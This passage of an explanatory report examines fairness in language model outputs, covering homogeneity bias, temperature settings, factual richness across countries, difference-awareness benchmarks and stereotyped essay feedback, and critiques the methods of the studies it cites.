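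Another of Lee and Lai's experiments may help reconcile the two sets of results. When the prompts didn't specify an activity, leaving GPT-4 to choose what to write about, its answers were consistently more varied for men than for women, but there was still no consistent gap between ethnic groups. A model might name as many sports for women as for men when asked, but bring up fewer topics when writing about women without a set activity. Asking people to rate the similarity of longer texts, with names and group labels removed, would help determine how much of the remaining gap comes from the embeddings.

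### Why raising the temperature fails

Lee tested whether raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, would reduce these differences in the stories about faces. The table shows how much more alike the stories were for Black people than for white people, and for women than for men. The differences are in standard deviations of the similarity scores at each temperature.

| Temperature | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
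|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black compared with white | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Women compared with men | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

As the temperature rose, the racial gap shrank and then reversed. The gender gap grew until the temperature reached 1.5, and it never disappeared. A developer who chose 1.5 to fix the racial gap would have got the largest gender gap of the five settings.

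The figures for a temperature of 2 may not be meaningful. Stories about every group became less alike as the temperature rose to 1.5, as expected, but became more alike again at 2, possibly because the text had become incoherent. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, raised the temperature of GPT-4 to make its answers more varied, but stopped at 1.4 because it had begun to write gibberish. At that temperature, its answers had more distinct word sequences than people's answers did, but were still less varied on the three measures that depend on meaning.

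Lee also varied top p, which limits the model's choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. The racial gap was largest (0.42) at a top p of 0.8 and smallest (0.09) at 0.2, while the gender gap stayed between 0.35 and 0.43. The racial gap can't simply be due to too little randomness, because it shrank both when raising the temperature made the model more random and when lowering top p from 0.8 to 0.2 made it less random.

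Another limit is that a higher temperature spreads the choices more evenly but does little to bring in a job to which the model gives almost no probability. In the invented example, suppose each job is a single token whose probability equals its share of the stories. At a temperature of 2, the Nigerians' jobs would change from 70%, 20% and 10% to about 52%, 28% and 20%, and their probability of differentiation would rise from 0.46 to 0.61. The Vermonters' score would stay at 0.75. Even if all three of the Nigerians' jobs were equally likely, their score would reach only 0.67.

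Raising the sampling temperature affects every token, including the ones that spell names and finish sentences. Two sets of stories can be equally unpredictable from one word to the next even if one of them always has the same plot, and in that case a higher temperature will mostly change the wording. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* cites evidence that models choose words more predictably when they write about minorities, which a higher temperature could counteract. But a comparison of six models writing about Black and white men and women found homogeneity bias in five of them and little matching difference in token-level uncertainty.

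Changing the prompt may work better. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it reliably made models' answers more varied, although they didn't compare social groups. Wang and colleagues found that giving a model detailed random personas, including pets and favourite meals, usually produced a wider range of answers than giving it a race or gender.

### Generated faces

In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) asked three image generators for portraits of people with particular jobs, home towns or surnames. They made 15,000 images with each generator and had a language model classify the apparent race of the person in each image. For all three generators, the images classified as Black resembled one another more than the images in any other group did.

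They also sorted the images by skin tone. Among images from Google's Imagen 4 Fast, faces in the darkest band had an average similarity of 0.405, compared with 0.183 in the next band. But the darkest band had only 40 faces, and if many came from the same few prompts, they would look alike for that reason. Face-recognition software computed the similarities, and it may be worse at telling dark-skinned faces apart, just as a text embedding may miss differences between stories about minorities.

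### How much variety is the right amount

Equal variety for every group is the easiest target to check. But the publisher's chatbot could meet it by making the Vermonters less varied, so that 70% of them are nurses. Equal variety may also be the wrong target when the groups differ. Nigeria has more than 200 million people and hundreds of languages, while Vermont has fewer than a million people, so a fair set of stories might well be more varied for Nigeria.

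Another possible target is the variety among real people. Wang and colleagues asked 3,200 Americans open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society, and asked four language models the same questions, instructing them to answer as a member of the relevant group. They compared 100 answers per question for each of 16 identities, after removing words that named the identity. The models' answers were less varied than the people's for nearly every group on nearly every measure. When they sorted each answer into one of five positions, GPT-4's 100 answers typically covered only three.

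This sameness was mostly general, since it affected white men too. Wang and colleagues argue that it does more harm to groups that others have long portrayed as one-dimensional. For instance, the models' answers about being non-binary often included complaints that people ignored the speaker's pronouns, while human participants disagreed about which pronouns to use and who counts as non-binary. Sorting the answers into positions may have exaggerated the shortfall in variety, because people placed their own answers on the scale while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers.

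More recent comparisons use opinion surveys. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles but 60% to 69% of the variation in models' simulated answers. The paper concludes that models exaggerate the differences between groups instead of flattening them. The figures also fit another explanation. The share of variation that a group explains is

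B / (B + W),

where B is the variation between groups and W is the variation within them. If B is 1 and W is 9, the share is 10%. If a model keeps B at 1 but W falls to 0.5, the share is 67%. Liberals and conservatives would be no further apart than in real life, but liberals would have almost stopped disagreeing with one another.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found too little variety of opinion among simulated members of the same party. It addresses this by giving each simulated person a few stable opinions that differ from the party's. Random noise would also add variety, but the same person would then give contradictory answers. By contrast, *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that groups with very different real opinions often received nearly the same simulated answers. A model may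 give distinct answers only for groups it strongly stereotypes.

Matching reality also raises a moral problem, because reality includes discrimination. Mucher and colleagues note that only 5% of American lawyers are Black, and ask whether an image generator should reproduce that figure or show a more equal profession. They leave the choice to the institutions that use the generator.

Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that variety has no meaning until someone specifies a context, and that the people affected should decide which differences matter. Some sameness is desirable. For example, outputs should never be abusive, and every version of a tenant's letter should give the same deadline.

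In Rios-Sialer's own experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote roughly 200 short love stories about a nurse for each of several openings. Three language models judged whether the nurse was male or female and whether the couple was same-sex. The table shows the average scores, which run from 0 to 1. The last column is the average distance of the stories from the typical story with that opening, so a low number means the stories were alike.

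| Opening | Female nurse | Male nurse | Same-sex couple | Distance from typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.319 |
| "the nurse and her partner" | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.035 |
| "the nurse and his partner" | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.622 |

On these features, the stories about female nurses were nearly identical and the stories about male nurses were far more varied. But some of the extra variety came from a mistake. In a number of the stories that began with "his partner", Claude introduced a man who wasn't a nurse and made the nurse a woman. Removing those stories would improve the set but make it less varied. The result also depends on the chosen features, and scoring the nurses' ages, ambitions or personalities might have shown a different gap.

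## When outputs hold less detail and knowledge

Outputs can lack content as well as variety, and missing content can show up in a single answer. In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot what to know before moving to Burlington, Vermont. The answer mentions Lake Champlain, a shopping street closed to cars, and the students who compete for cheap flats. Someone else asks the same about Ibadan and reads that it is "a large city in Nigeria with a university, busy markets and many places to eat". This is true, but it is equally true of Lagos or Kano. The answer leaves out the railway to Lagos and names no neighbourhoods.

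The second answer is accurate but thin. Richness is the amount of specific, correct and relevant content in an output, and researchers can measure several parts of it separately. The most direct measure is the number of correct, specific facts. Another is the range of options or considerations, such as whether the answer includes one neighbourhood or five. A third is depth, which is how fully the answer explains them, for instance whether it includes the reason one area is cheaper. Range of vocabulary is the weakest indicator, because someone can say very little in many different words. An output can also do well on one measure and badly on another, as when a bare list of 12 neighbourhoods has range but no depth.

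### Counting words and counting facts

Length is easy to measure, but padding inflates it. The usual measure of vocabulary is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur. A 50-word answer with 40 different words scores 0.8, while a 500-word answer with 250 different words scores 0.5. Grammar also affects the ratio. In Turkish, "my house" is one word, *evim*, and "in my house" is a different word, *evimde*, so a Turkish text tends to have a higher ratio than its English translation. The ratio is therefore only useful for comparing texts of the same length in the same language.

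A better method is to count facts. FActScore, a widely used measure, uses a language model to split a text into atomic facts, the smallest claims that can be checked separately. The model then looks for support for each fact in a reference source. *Multi-FAct* (2024) applied this method to biographies in nine languages, because biographies split easily into independent claims.

Suppose a chatbot writes two 200-word biographies, and a checker gets these results:

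| | First biography | Second biography |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20 | 6 |
| Supported claims | 18 | 6 |
| Share of claims supported | 90% | 100% |
| Supported claims per 100 words | 9 | 3 |

FActScore is based on the share of claims that are supported, so the second biography scores higher even though it has only a third as many facts. The rest of its 200 words might be praise for the subject's passion and lasting legacy, which nobody can check. To measure richness, a researcher has to report the number of supported claims as well as the share.

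Even that number depends on the reference source. If each biography contained 20 true facts, but the source covered 90% of the first person's and 30% of the second's, the counts would also be 18 and 6, and the gap would come entirely from the source.

The problem is large in practice. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) checked generated biographies against the web and then against each subject's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only about two-fifths of the claims that the web supported. The model without extra factuality training averaged 12.0 supported claims per response when checked against the web and 5.5 when checked against Wikipedia. Two training methods scored below this model on the web check but above it on the Wikipedia check. The study also shows that padding can raise this score, because a checker can count repeated claims, irrelevant claims and sentences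 that claim nothing as supported.

Comparing languages adds another source of error. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) acknowledges assuming that its checking model was equally good in every language, which isn't true. The checker sometimes scored a text below 100% even when comparing it against itself.

### Everyday life in 16 places

Bengio and colleagues report that models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but 12% about Ethiopian culture. The figures come from *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which asked the same 500 questions, such as what snack young children usually eat, about 16 countries and regions. People from each place, typically five per question, supplied the accepted answers. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across 16 models, all from 2024 or earlier.

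| Place | Language of the question | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 79.2 |
| Spain | Spanish | 69.1 |
| Iran | Persian | 50.8 |
| North Korea | Korean | 41.9 |
| Northern Nigeria | Hausa | 21.2 |
| Ethiopia | Amharic | 12.2 |

The 67-point gap between the United States and Ethiopia reflects language as well as cultural knowledge, because the language changes along with the country. Models did better on Ethiopia when the questions were in English. The scoring may also have penalised some languages, since a program matched each answer to the accepted ones, and Myung and colleagues concede that it missed some correct answers in a different form.

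The two Koreas allow a cleaner comparison because the questions about both were in Korean. GPT-4, the best model in the study, scored 31.6 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea. Some of the gap was also due to wording, since GPT-4 sometimes used words that only South Koreans use. But most of its wrong answers about North Korea described life in the South, which reflects a lack of knowledge.

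Like the Ibadan answer, other wrong answers lacked detail. GPT-4 often answered questions about food in West Java with "seblak", a famous local dish, whatever the question was. Reviewers judged 48% of the wrong answers they examined for Ethiopia to be stereotypical.

More recent results are consistent with this, though they don't show how large the gap is for the strongest current models. *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7* (2026) describes a system that looks up cultural documents before it answers but still performed worse in Amharic, Hausa and Sundanese. *ListQA* (2026) tests answers in the form of lists, which are well suited to measuring richness because a score can penalise missing items as well as wrong ones. Models of every family and size did worst on African and Asian content. But 78% of the questions are about North America, so a model could improve greatly on Africa without much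 change in its overall score.

### National statistics

Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, including population and unemployment, for about 200 countries. If *a* is the model's answer and *b* the true figure, the error is

|a − b| / max(a, b)

An answer of 5% for a country with 4% unemployment has an error of 0.2. The average error was 0.346 for high-income countries and 0.480 for low-income ones. It was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa.

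Matching the questions doesn't make them equally hard. Almost everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model can guess that figure without information specific to that country, but access varies widely among poor countries. The researchers also left out the roughly 11% of answers from which they couldn't extract a number. Still, the income gap appeared in nearly every model and for most of the statistics.

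*MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a newer benchmark, tests reasoning about places. All the models it tested were more accurate on high-income regions when they answered from memory. The gap ranged from 1.0 percentage point for Qwen3.5-35B to 5.8 for Gemini 3 Flash. It looks smaller than the gap in *WorldBench*, but the two can't be compared directly because *WorldBench* measures numerical error and *MultiGlobeQA* measures the share of correct answers.

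National income isn't the only factor. *TiEBe*, a 2025 benchmark built from notable events, found large differences between regions. According to *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), models recalled American events better than French or Brazilian ones. France is rich, so its disadvantage more likely comes from how much English-language text covers its events.

### Travel advice, towns and restaurants

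Exam questions test a model's knowledge, but not how much of it appears in responses to open requests. Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi (2024), in *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, asked five models for travel advice and for stories set in towns across 190 countries. They counted the places each response named, calculated its type-token ratio, and measured how distinctive its words were compared with those in responses about other places. The table shows how GPT-4's scores correlated with a country's GDP per person.

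| | Travel advice | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctive words | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Places named | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Type-token ratio | −0.26 | 0.14 (not significant) |

Stories set in North America named about twice as many places as stories set in sub-Saharan Africa. GPT-4's travel advice for sub-Saharan Africa was 43% less distinctive. The correlation with income is a moderate 0.49, so income accounts for about 24% of the variation between countries (0.49² ≈ 0.24).

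For travel advice, the type-token ratio suggests the opposite, a richer vocabulary for poorer countries. Shorter answers would also produce this result, which is a good reason not to rely on the ratio. The count of places may include invented or distant ones, because Bhagat and colleagues did not check whether the places existed or were near the town.

Bengio and colleagues also warn that models under-represent disadvantaged places in recommendations, and suggest that a chatbot might leave out restaurants in poorer areas. The study they cite, *Unequal Opportunities* (2025), instead asked models to recommend American cities and towns to move to, visit or start a business in. It found consistent demographic biases that could make well-known places even richer.

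Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked five models for restaurant recommendations in 304 neighbourhoods of five American cities, using 320 invented user profiles for each neighbourhood. On average, 31.1% of the restaurants named did not match any real local one. The rate was 24.3% for GPT-6 Luna, the newer of the two OpenAI models, and web search reduced it significantly in only two of the five cities.

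Models invented more restaurants in neighbourhoods with fewer online reviews, fewer visits and fewer graduates. A neighbourhood's median income did not predict how many real restaurants the models left out, and they invented slightly more restaurants where incomes were higher. This is evidence against the simple version of the warning, but it is not conclusive, because the estimates hold reviews and visits constant. If restaurants in poorer areas get fewer reviews, and models overlook them for that reason, the omissions would show up as an effect of reviews and not of income.

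The researchers then gave the models a list of 100 real restaurants in each neighbourhood and told them to choose ten. The models stopped inventing restaurants, but on average 41.5% of the list was never chosen for any of the 320 profiles. If a model had chosen at random, the chance of missing a particular restaurant every time would have been 0.9³²⁰, which is practically zero.

Some of this selectivity may be useful, because a recommendation should leave out bad restaurants. To show a shortfall, we would need evidence that the missing restaurants were as good as the ones the models chose. But restaurants in neighbourhoods with fewer reviews were more likely to go unmentioned even when their names were on the list, so the omissions can't be because the model lacked their names.

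### Detail about individual people

A model can write a detailed and accurate biography only of someone it has learned about, so its biographies should be less rich for groups it recognises less well. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measured how well models recognise people by name. Among computer science professors, men scored 0.085 higher than women on its recognition scale, a statistically significant gap. Among writers, the gap was 0.015 and could easily be due to chance.

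The result for professors is hard to interpret. The researchers used a program to guess each person's gender from their first name and dropped the names it couldn't classify. Many of those were East Asian names, which models also recognise less well, so the paper doesn't present 0.085 as an estimate of the effect of gender alone. The figure also measures recognition, and a model might recognise two people equally well but still write more about one of them.

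The person in a generated text can also be imaginary. Researchers sometimes ask a model to answer as someone such as a Black woman or a conservative, and want it to portray a plausible individual. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduced a test that uses two scores to assess whether the model produces a caricature instead.

The first, individuation, tests whether the simulated person's answers differ from those of an unspecified person. The researchers train a classifier to tell the two sets of answers apart. If the classifier can't, the description has had no detectable effect on the answers.

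The second score, exaggeration, measures how much of an answer is about the group instead of the topic. The model first writes as the described person with no set topic, then about the topic as an unspecified person. The embeddings of these two sets of text define a line from the group to the topic. The score depends on how close the simulated answer lies to the group's end.

Suppose the person is a Vermont dairy farmer and the topic is computers. An answer about a laptop that keeps losing its wireless connection in the barn would fall near the topic end of the scale. An answer about hard work, the land and the values of rural life would fall near the group end, and would be a caricature if it was also easy to distinguish from an unspecified person's answer. GPT-4 was more likely to produce caricatures for political groups and marginalised racial and ethnic groups, and for general, uncontroversial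 topics.

The test can detect when a group label has displaced everything else in an answer, but it can't measure how much individual detail the answer contains. An answer such as "Computers are useful for work" would not be exaggerated, but it would contain almost no information. Measuring richness would require counting details specific to the individual, such as the barn.

*Shachi* (2025), a framework for running simulations with language models, uses the test as one of its benchmark tasks. It reproduced the original experiment with 15 personas, 30 topics and GPT-3.5, which shows that the method can be repeated but not whether newer models caricature people less.

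*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) found a failure that resembles low individuation when it had four models predict how satisfied survey respondents were with their lives. After adjustment for income, health and other individual traits, the differences between countries in the real answers ranged from −2.1 to +1.0. All four models greatly understated these differences, even though each prompt named the respondent's country. A label can therefore have too much influence on one task and too little on another.

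### Whether a thin record is an excuse

Models learn from what people have written, and people have written much more about some groups than others. Yunus, Chen and Demartini (2025), in *Exploring Wikipedia Gender Diversity Over Time*, report that around 17% of English Wikipedia articles are about women. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) found that a few locations account for most of the cultural content in both pretraining text and fine-tuning examples. Other places are often described in languages with little text, which makes them even harder for a model to learn about.

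The record is itself skewed. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, cites evidence that Wikidata reflects real-world gender diversity while Wikipedia amplifies the gender imbalance. A model that reproduced Wikipedia perfectly would also reproduce this amplified imbalance.

Countries named more often in training text tend to get richer output. For GPT-4, the number of times a country was mentioned in one large text collection correlated at 0.47 with how distinctive the travel advice for that country was, slightly more than GDP did. Bhagat and colleagues used this public collection as a substitute because they couldn't inspect GPT-4's own training data.

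A thin record often explains less than it seems to, because it limits an answer only when it contains fewer facts than the answer needs. A 200-word biography, for example, has room for about 20 facts. If sources contain 200 facts about one person and 40 about another, both records contain more than enough. The difference between them wouldn't explain why the second biography had only six facts.

The World Bank statistics are a real case of this. The bank publishes them for nearly every country, rich or poor, and a model needs only one number to answer each question. Moayeri and colleagues think models probably saw this data in training, because some cited the World Bank while giving wrong figures. A figure for the United States presumably also appears in thousands of news articles, and one for Niger in far fewer. When Cohere's model could search the internet before answering, the difference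 in error between its best- and worst-served income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

Search helps less when the documents it finds are also uneven. In *MultiGlobeQA*, giving models the correct reference facts widened the gap in favour of high-income regions, to between 4.4 and 9.0 points. High-income regions had about twice as many of these facts as low-income ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having less evidence from the effect of using it poorly.

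There is almost nothing to find about some people and places, so demanding equal detail about them would encourage invention. When asked for Azerbaijan's most famous basketball player, GPT-4 named "Ruslan Cfrov", who doesn't seem to exist. A short answer admitting ignorance would have been better. When asked for travel advice, GPT-4 sometimes responded that it was unfamiliar with the destination, more often for poorer countries.

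Developers can also collect common knowledge that is seldom written down. *BLEnD* tests much knowledge of this kind, such as what people keep in their backyards. For Ethiopia, the researchers recruited five people who had spent most of their lives there to answer questions that models usually got wrong.

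## When a different answer is a worse one

A matched-prompt test can show that a model gives two groups different answers, but it takes an argument to show that one group got worse service. The argument has three premises:

1. Two requests differ only in a group cue.
2. The cue is irrelevant, meaning that it makes no difference to what a good answer would contain.
3. When requests differ only in an irrelevant cue, a model should answer them equally well.

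If the model then answers one request less well, it has served that user worse for no good reason. The first premise fails when a cue comes with another difference, as when the tweets in African American English contained more swearing than their standard versions. The other two premises depend on what users need, which is harder to check.

Different answers can be equally good. The two tenants could get letters with different openings and tones that would both get the deposit back. Giving everyone the same answer can also serve some people worse than others. If someone in Vermont and someone in Lagos ask when their tax returns are due, "April 15" is right only for the person in Vermont.

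People disagree about which cues a system should respond to. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, showed 491 people in the United States short replies like those messaging apps suggest, and asked whether the suggestions should change with the sender's name, country, dialect or style. More people favoured adapting to style than to names. One participant thought "a safe trip" was a better wish than "a fun trip" for someone going to a country at war. Others thought any adaptation risked a false assumption. One of them edited a suggestion to meet a visitor from Afghanistan at a bar, replacing the bar with a "nearby place" to avoid assuming the visitor drank.

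### Whether the cue is irrelevant

The tenants' past homes don't affect their deposits, but having moved from Nigeria could matter if they asked how to open a bank account, because a recent immigrant may have a foreign passport and no American credit history. An American who had worked in Nigeria for a few years could have written the same sentence, though, so a good answer would cover both possibilities or ask which applies.

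*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* turns the second premise into an automated check. A language model checks whether removing a stated identity would change the information needed for the answer. If it wouldn't, the software deletes the identity before the question is answered. For example, if a user mentions being a high school student and then asks what the sign of the covenant is for Jewish males, the software should delete the mention of high school but keep the word "Jewish".

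The researchers checked 500 questions and agreed with the software's rewriting 98.8% of the time. In one of the few errors, it deleted "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. But most of these decisions were easy, because the researchers had attached identities to general-knowledge questions where identity was irrelevant. Software that deleted every attached identity would also have done well. Questions about medicine or law would be a harder test, since age, sex and nationality often matter there.

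Deleting irrelevant identities made accuracy more equal across identities. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.3's accuracy for each of 18 identities differed from its overall average by a mean of 0.9 percentage points before the deletions and 0.15 after. Its accuracy was then about the same as when nobody stated an identity.

### What could justify a difference

In *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, a DeepMind paper on designing tests for language models, Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022) define capability fairness as performance that is "equal, or justifiably different, across groups", which leaves room for differences based on relevant cues. They added this category alongside representational and allocational harm partly because performance is easier to test than real-world outcomes such as who gets a loan. They don't explain what would justify a difference.

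Under this definition, a difference in content needs justification only when one group's answer is worse on some measure. If a tenant in Lagos and a tenant in Vermont each get correct advice about their own law, the performance is equal even though the advice differs.

A worse answer may be justified if no better one is available, as when nobody has written about a small town. It may also be justified if the user gains something in return, as when a simpler explanation omits a minor detail but lets them follow the rest.

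### Models that wrongly treat groups alike

When a cue is relevant, ignoring it can make an answer wrong. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) call the ability to recognise such cases "difference awareness". They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were based on treating groups alike.

Eight new benchmarks contain 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The groups differ in a way that matters in half of the questions but not in the other half. Four of the benchmarks are descriptive, meaning their answers rest on facts. One legal question describes a clothing store that bans headwear and asks which item it might stop a job applicant from wearing. The correct answer is a baseball cap rather than a hijab, because American employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. The other four benchmarks are normative, meaning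 their answers depend on values. One question asks whether a member of the Lakota tribe or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume contest. Its counterpart asks the same about a tiara, which either may wear.

Wang and colleagues use two scores. Let A be the number of correct answers to the 1,000 questions where the group matters, and W the number of times the model wrongly picks a group in the other 1,000. Then

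difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

A model with 600 correct answers and 200 wrong picks would score 0.60 on difference awareness and 0.75 on contextual awareness. Random guessing gives about 0.33 on both. Neither score means much alone, because a model that never treated groups alike, but always picked the right group when it mattered, would have perfect difference awareness and a contextual awareness of only 0.50.

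The researchers tested ten models from 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored between 0.95 and 1.0 on older fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. Models with better general knowledge scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness.

Telling a model to be unbiased nearly always lowered its difference awareness. Some models correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but answered "neither" when told to be fair. When prompts encouraged models to recognise differences, the models also reported differences where there were none. So a developer who tries to close a performance gap by telling a model to ignore groups may introduce new errors.

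In the paper's two most striking examples, Claude stated that army fitness requirements were the same for men and women, and Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China. Both prompts had told the model not to rely on stereotypes, so the examples illustrate the effect of such instructions more than the models' ordinary behaviour.

A low benchmark score can also have more than one explanation. A model may get a descriptive question wrong because it doesn't know the facts, such as whether Togo or Sierra Leone has a higher percentage of Christians. A low score on a normative benchmark may reflect different values. One benchmark assumes that affirmative action is needed in well-paid jobs where minorities are underrepresented, and someone who opposes affirmative action would count the "wrong" answers as right. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their values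 are open to dispute and generally advise against averaging the eight scores.

### Whether models lack the ability

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, offer another explanation, borrowed from psychology. People who face a hard question sometimes answer an easier one without noticing. A model has to work out whether a group difference matters and what follows from it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it instead falls back on the simpler rule of treating everyone the same, even though it can recognise the difference.

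They tested this idea by splitting the task into two steps. The model first chose which of two principles from the philosopher John Rawls applied, equal liberty or the greatest benefit to the least advantaged, and then answered the question. They compared this method with four other ways of prompting, using ten models and the four normative benchmarks. The two-step method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 cases. The table shows percentage scores for GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newer models. Overall accuracy covers both kinds of question.

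| Benchmark | Difference awareness, direct | Difference awareness, two steps | Overall accuracy, direct | Overall accuracy, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17.2 | 41.9 | 57.1 | 68.9 |
| Harmful phrases | 27.1 | 43.6 | 59.5 | 68.9 |
| Affirmative action | 76.8 | 89.7 | 60.4 | 51.9 |
| Cultural appropriation | 39.8 | 55.8 | 67.9 | 60.5 |

Overall accuracy rose on the first two benchmarks and fell on the other two. On affirmative action, the model gained about 130 correct answers on questions where the group mattered and lost about 300 on questions where it didn't. In the first step, it had decided that the group mattered in 96.7% of the questions, but it mattered in only half of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can move the shortcut to the first step instead of removing it.

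When they replaced the model's first-step choice with the correct one, its accuracy on affirmative action rose from 51.9% to 85.9%, so its main weakness there was judging whether the group mattered. That looks more like a missing ability than the theory suggests. On the harmful phrases, it scored 69.0% when given the correct choice and 68.4% when given the opposite one, so the improvement on that benchmark must have come from something other than correctly judging whether the group mattered.

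The researchers found further support inside seven open models. Switching off the neurons most associated with each principle lowered scores on the matching questions, which suggests that the models represent both principles. In six of the seven models, activity leaned towards equal treatment in over 70% of the questions. This fits the theory, but training that rewarded equal treatment could also produce this pattern.

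A simpler explanation is that the models couldn't write out any reasoning before answering. The setup limited each output to a single token, so the two-step method gave the model an extra step that direct answering didn't. Comparing the two-step method with a model that could reason freely before answering would show whether splitting the task has any further benefit.

### Feedback on the same essay

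Many people want teaching to adapt to the student. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) tested how descriptions of a student changed a model's feedback on writing. They used 600 essays by American eighth-graders (about 13 years old). Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that the "face" in photographs of Mars is a natural landform.

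The researchers prompted GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama models to act as an English teacher and give the feedback on each essay that would "best address the student's needs". They then added one sentence to the prompt, such as "The student has an English language learner designation", and ran the same essay again.

The title refers to people's tendency to name a minority and leave the majority unnamed. In an example from Rauh and colleagues, "the man" is assumed to be straight, while a gay man is called "the gay man". Linguists call the named group marked. Tan and colleagues compared English learners and students with learning disabilities to students they didn't describe. They compared the other groups to an explicit opposite, such as white, male, motivated or high-achieving students.

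They compared each word's odds of appearing in the two sets of feedback, with an adjustment that prevents rare words from producing extreme results. They kept the 20 words most typical of each description, excluding words about the essay topics, and measured what share of the feedback those words made up.

| Description | Typical words | Share with no description (%) | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
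| Low-achieving | should, spelling, correct, error | 10.6 | 2.4 |
| English learner | formal, spelling, verb, apostrophe | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Learning disability | try, great, easier, simpler | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, interesting, love | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Black | experience, perspective, systemic, powerful | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Hispanic | formal, cultural, family, English | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Asian | culture, respect, academic, polished | 2.4 | 1.4 |
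| Female | respectful, love, empathy, feel | 6.1 | 0.6 |

Students described as low-achieving got short, directive comments on mechanics, such as "Please fix the spelling error in 'loooked'." Feedback for high achievers contained more words such as "consider", "expanding" and "compelling", which present a revision as the writer's choice. Feedback for English learners used words about spelling and grammar more often, and words such as "evidence", "argument" and "reasoning" less often.

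Describing students by race led the models to give stereotyped feedback. The models encouraged Black students to write about personal experience and systemic problems, and corrected Hispanic students' English. GPT-4o told a student described as Asian to capitalise "I" to show "self-respect and attention to detail". Feedback for white students concentrated on evidence and structure. Giving only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, had smaller and less consistent effects.

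The increases in the table measure the size of the change, but they aren't independent proof that it exists. Tan and colleagues chose the words because they were typical of each description, then counted them in the same feedback, so some increase was guaranteed. The results for race and gender are also less stable, with only 24% to 38% of the top words the same for both essay topics, compared with 63% to 72% for learning needs and motivation.

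Calling a student low-achieving raised the share of directive words in the feedback by 2.4 points compared with feedback for undescribed students, while calling a student high-achieving lowered it by 4.3. Much of the contrast between the two groups therefore comes from the models giving high achievers less directive feedback than usual.

Some of this is arguably good teaching. The prompt asked the models to address the student's needs, and someone learning English may want help with verb tenses. "Change this to the past tense" is easier to act on than "consider rephrasing". A teacher who gave every student the same comments would ignore useful information. Tan and colleagues accept that adapting to a student is "not inherently undesirable" and may be better than ignoring differences.

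The case against different feedback starts with the essays being the same. Spelling mistakes are visible whoever made them, so the English learner designation gives the model little extra information about which errors need correcting, and even less about whether the student can build an argument. An English learner who needs help with evidence won't get it from a comment about apostrophes, and could finish the year writing neater essays without developing better ideas. Tan and colleagues conclude that attention to language displaced comments on ideas.

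The study's measures don't quite establish this, because they are relative. If a model kept every comment on ideas and added five on spelling, "evidence" would make up a smaller share of the words even though the student had lost nothing. Counting the comments of each kind would settle the question. The study also didn't test whether students wrote better after reading the feedback, which is the best measure of its quality.

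The case against giving students different feedback is stronger for race, because being Hispanic isn't a learning need and isn't evidence of how well a student knows English. For English learners, a tool could avoid the dilemma by commenting on the argument first and listing the language corrections separately.

### Testing adaptations in hard cases

Four questions help distinguish a useful adaptation from worse service. Did the user ask for it? Is the cue that prompted it relevant? Does the adapted answer keep the facts? Can the user see the change and undo it?

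**Simpler words for a stated reading level.** Suppose a tenant writes, "I read at about a sixth-grade level. How do I get my deposit back?" The chatbot has good reason to use simple words, since she has more or less asked for them. Short sentences can still give the 21-day deadline and mention the small-claims court. If the chatbot leaves out the court because it is hard to explain, she gets less help.

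*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation* suggests that this risk is real but manageable. The researchers had models adapt their style to a high school student or someone with a PhD. Simply telling the models to adapt made accuracy less equal across users on two of three benchmarks. Writing a neutral answer first, rewording it, and then checking that its meaning hadn't changed kept the gaps small, and the reading level still differed greatly. The researchers measured reading level with a formula based on the length of words and sentences, so the result doesn't show that readers understood more.

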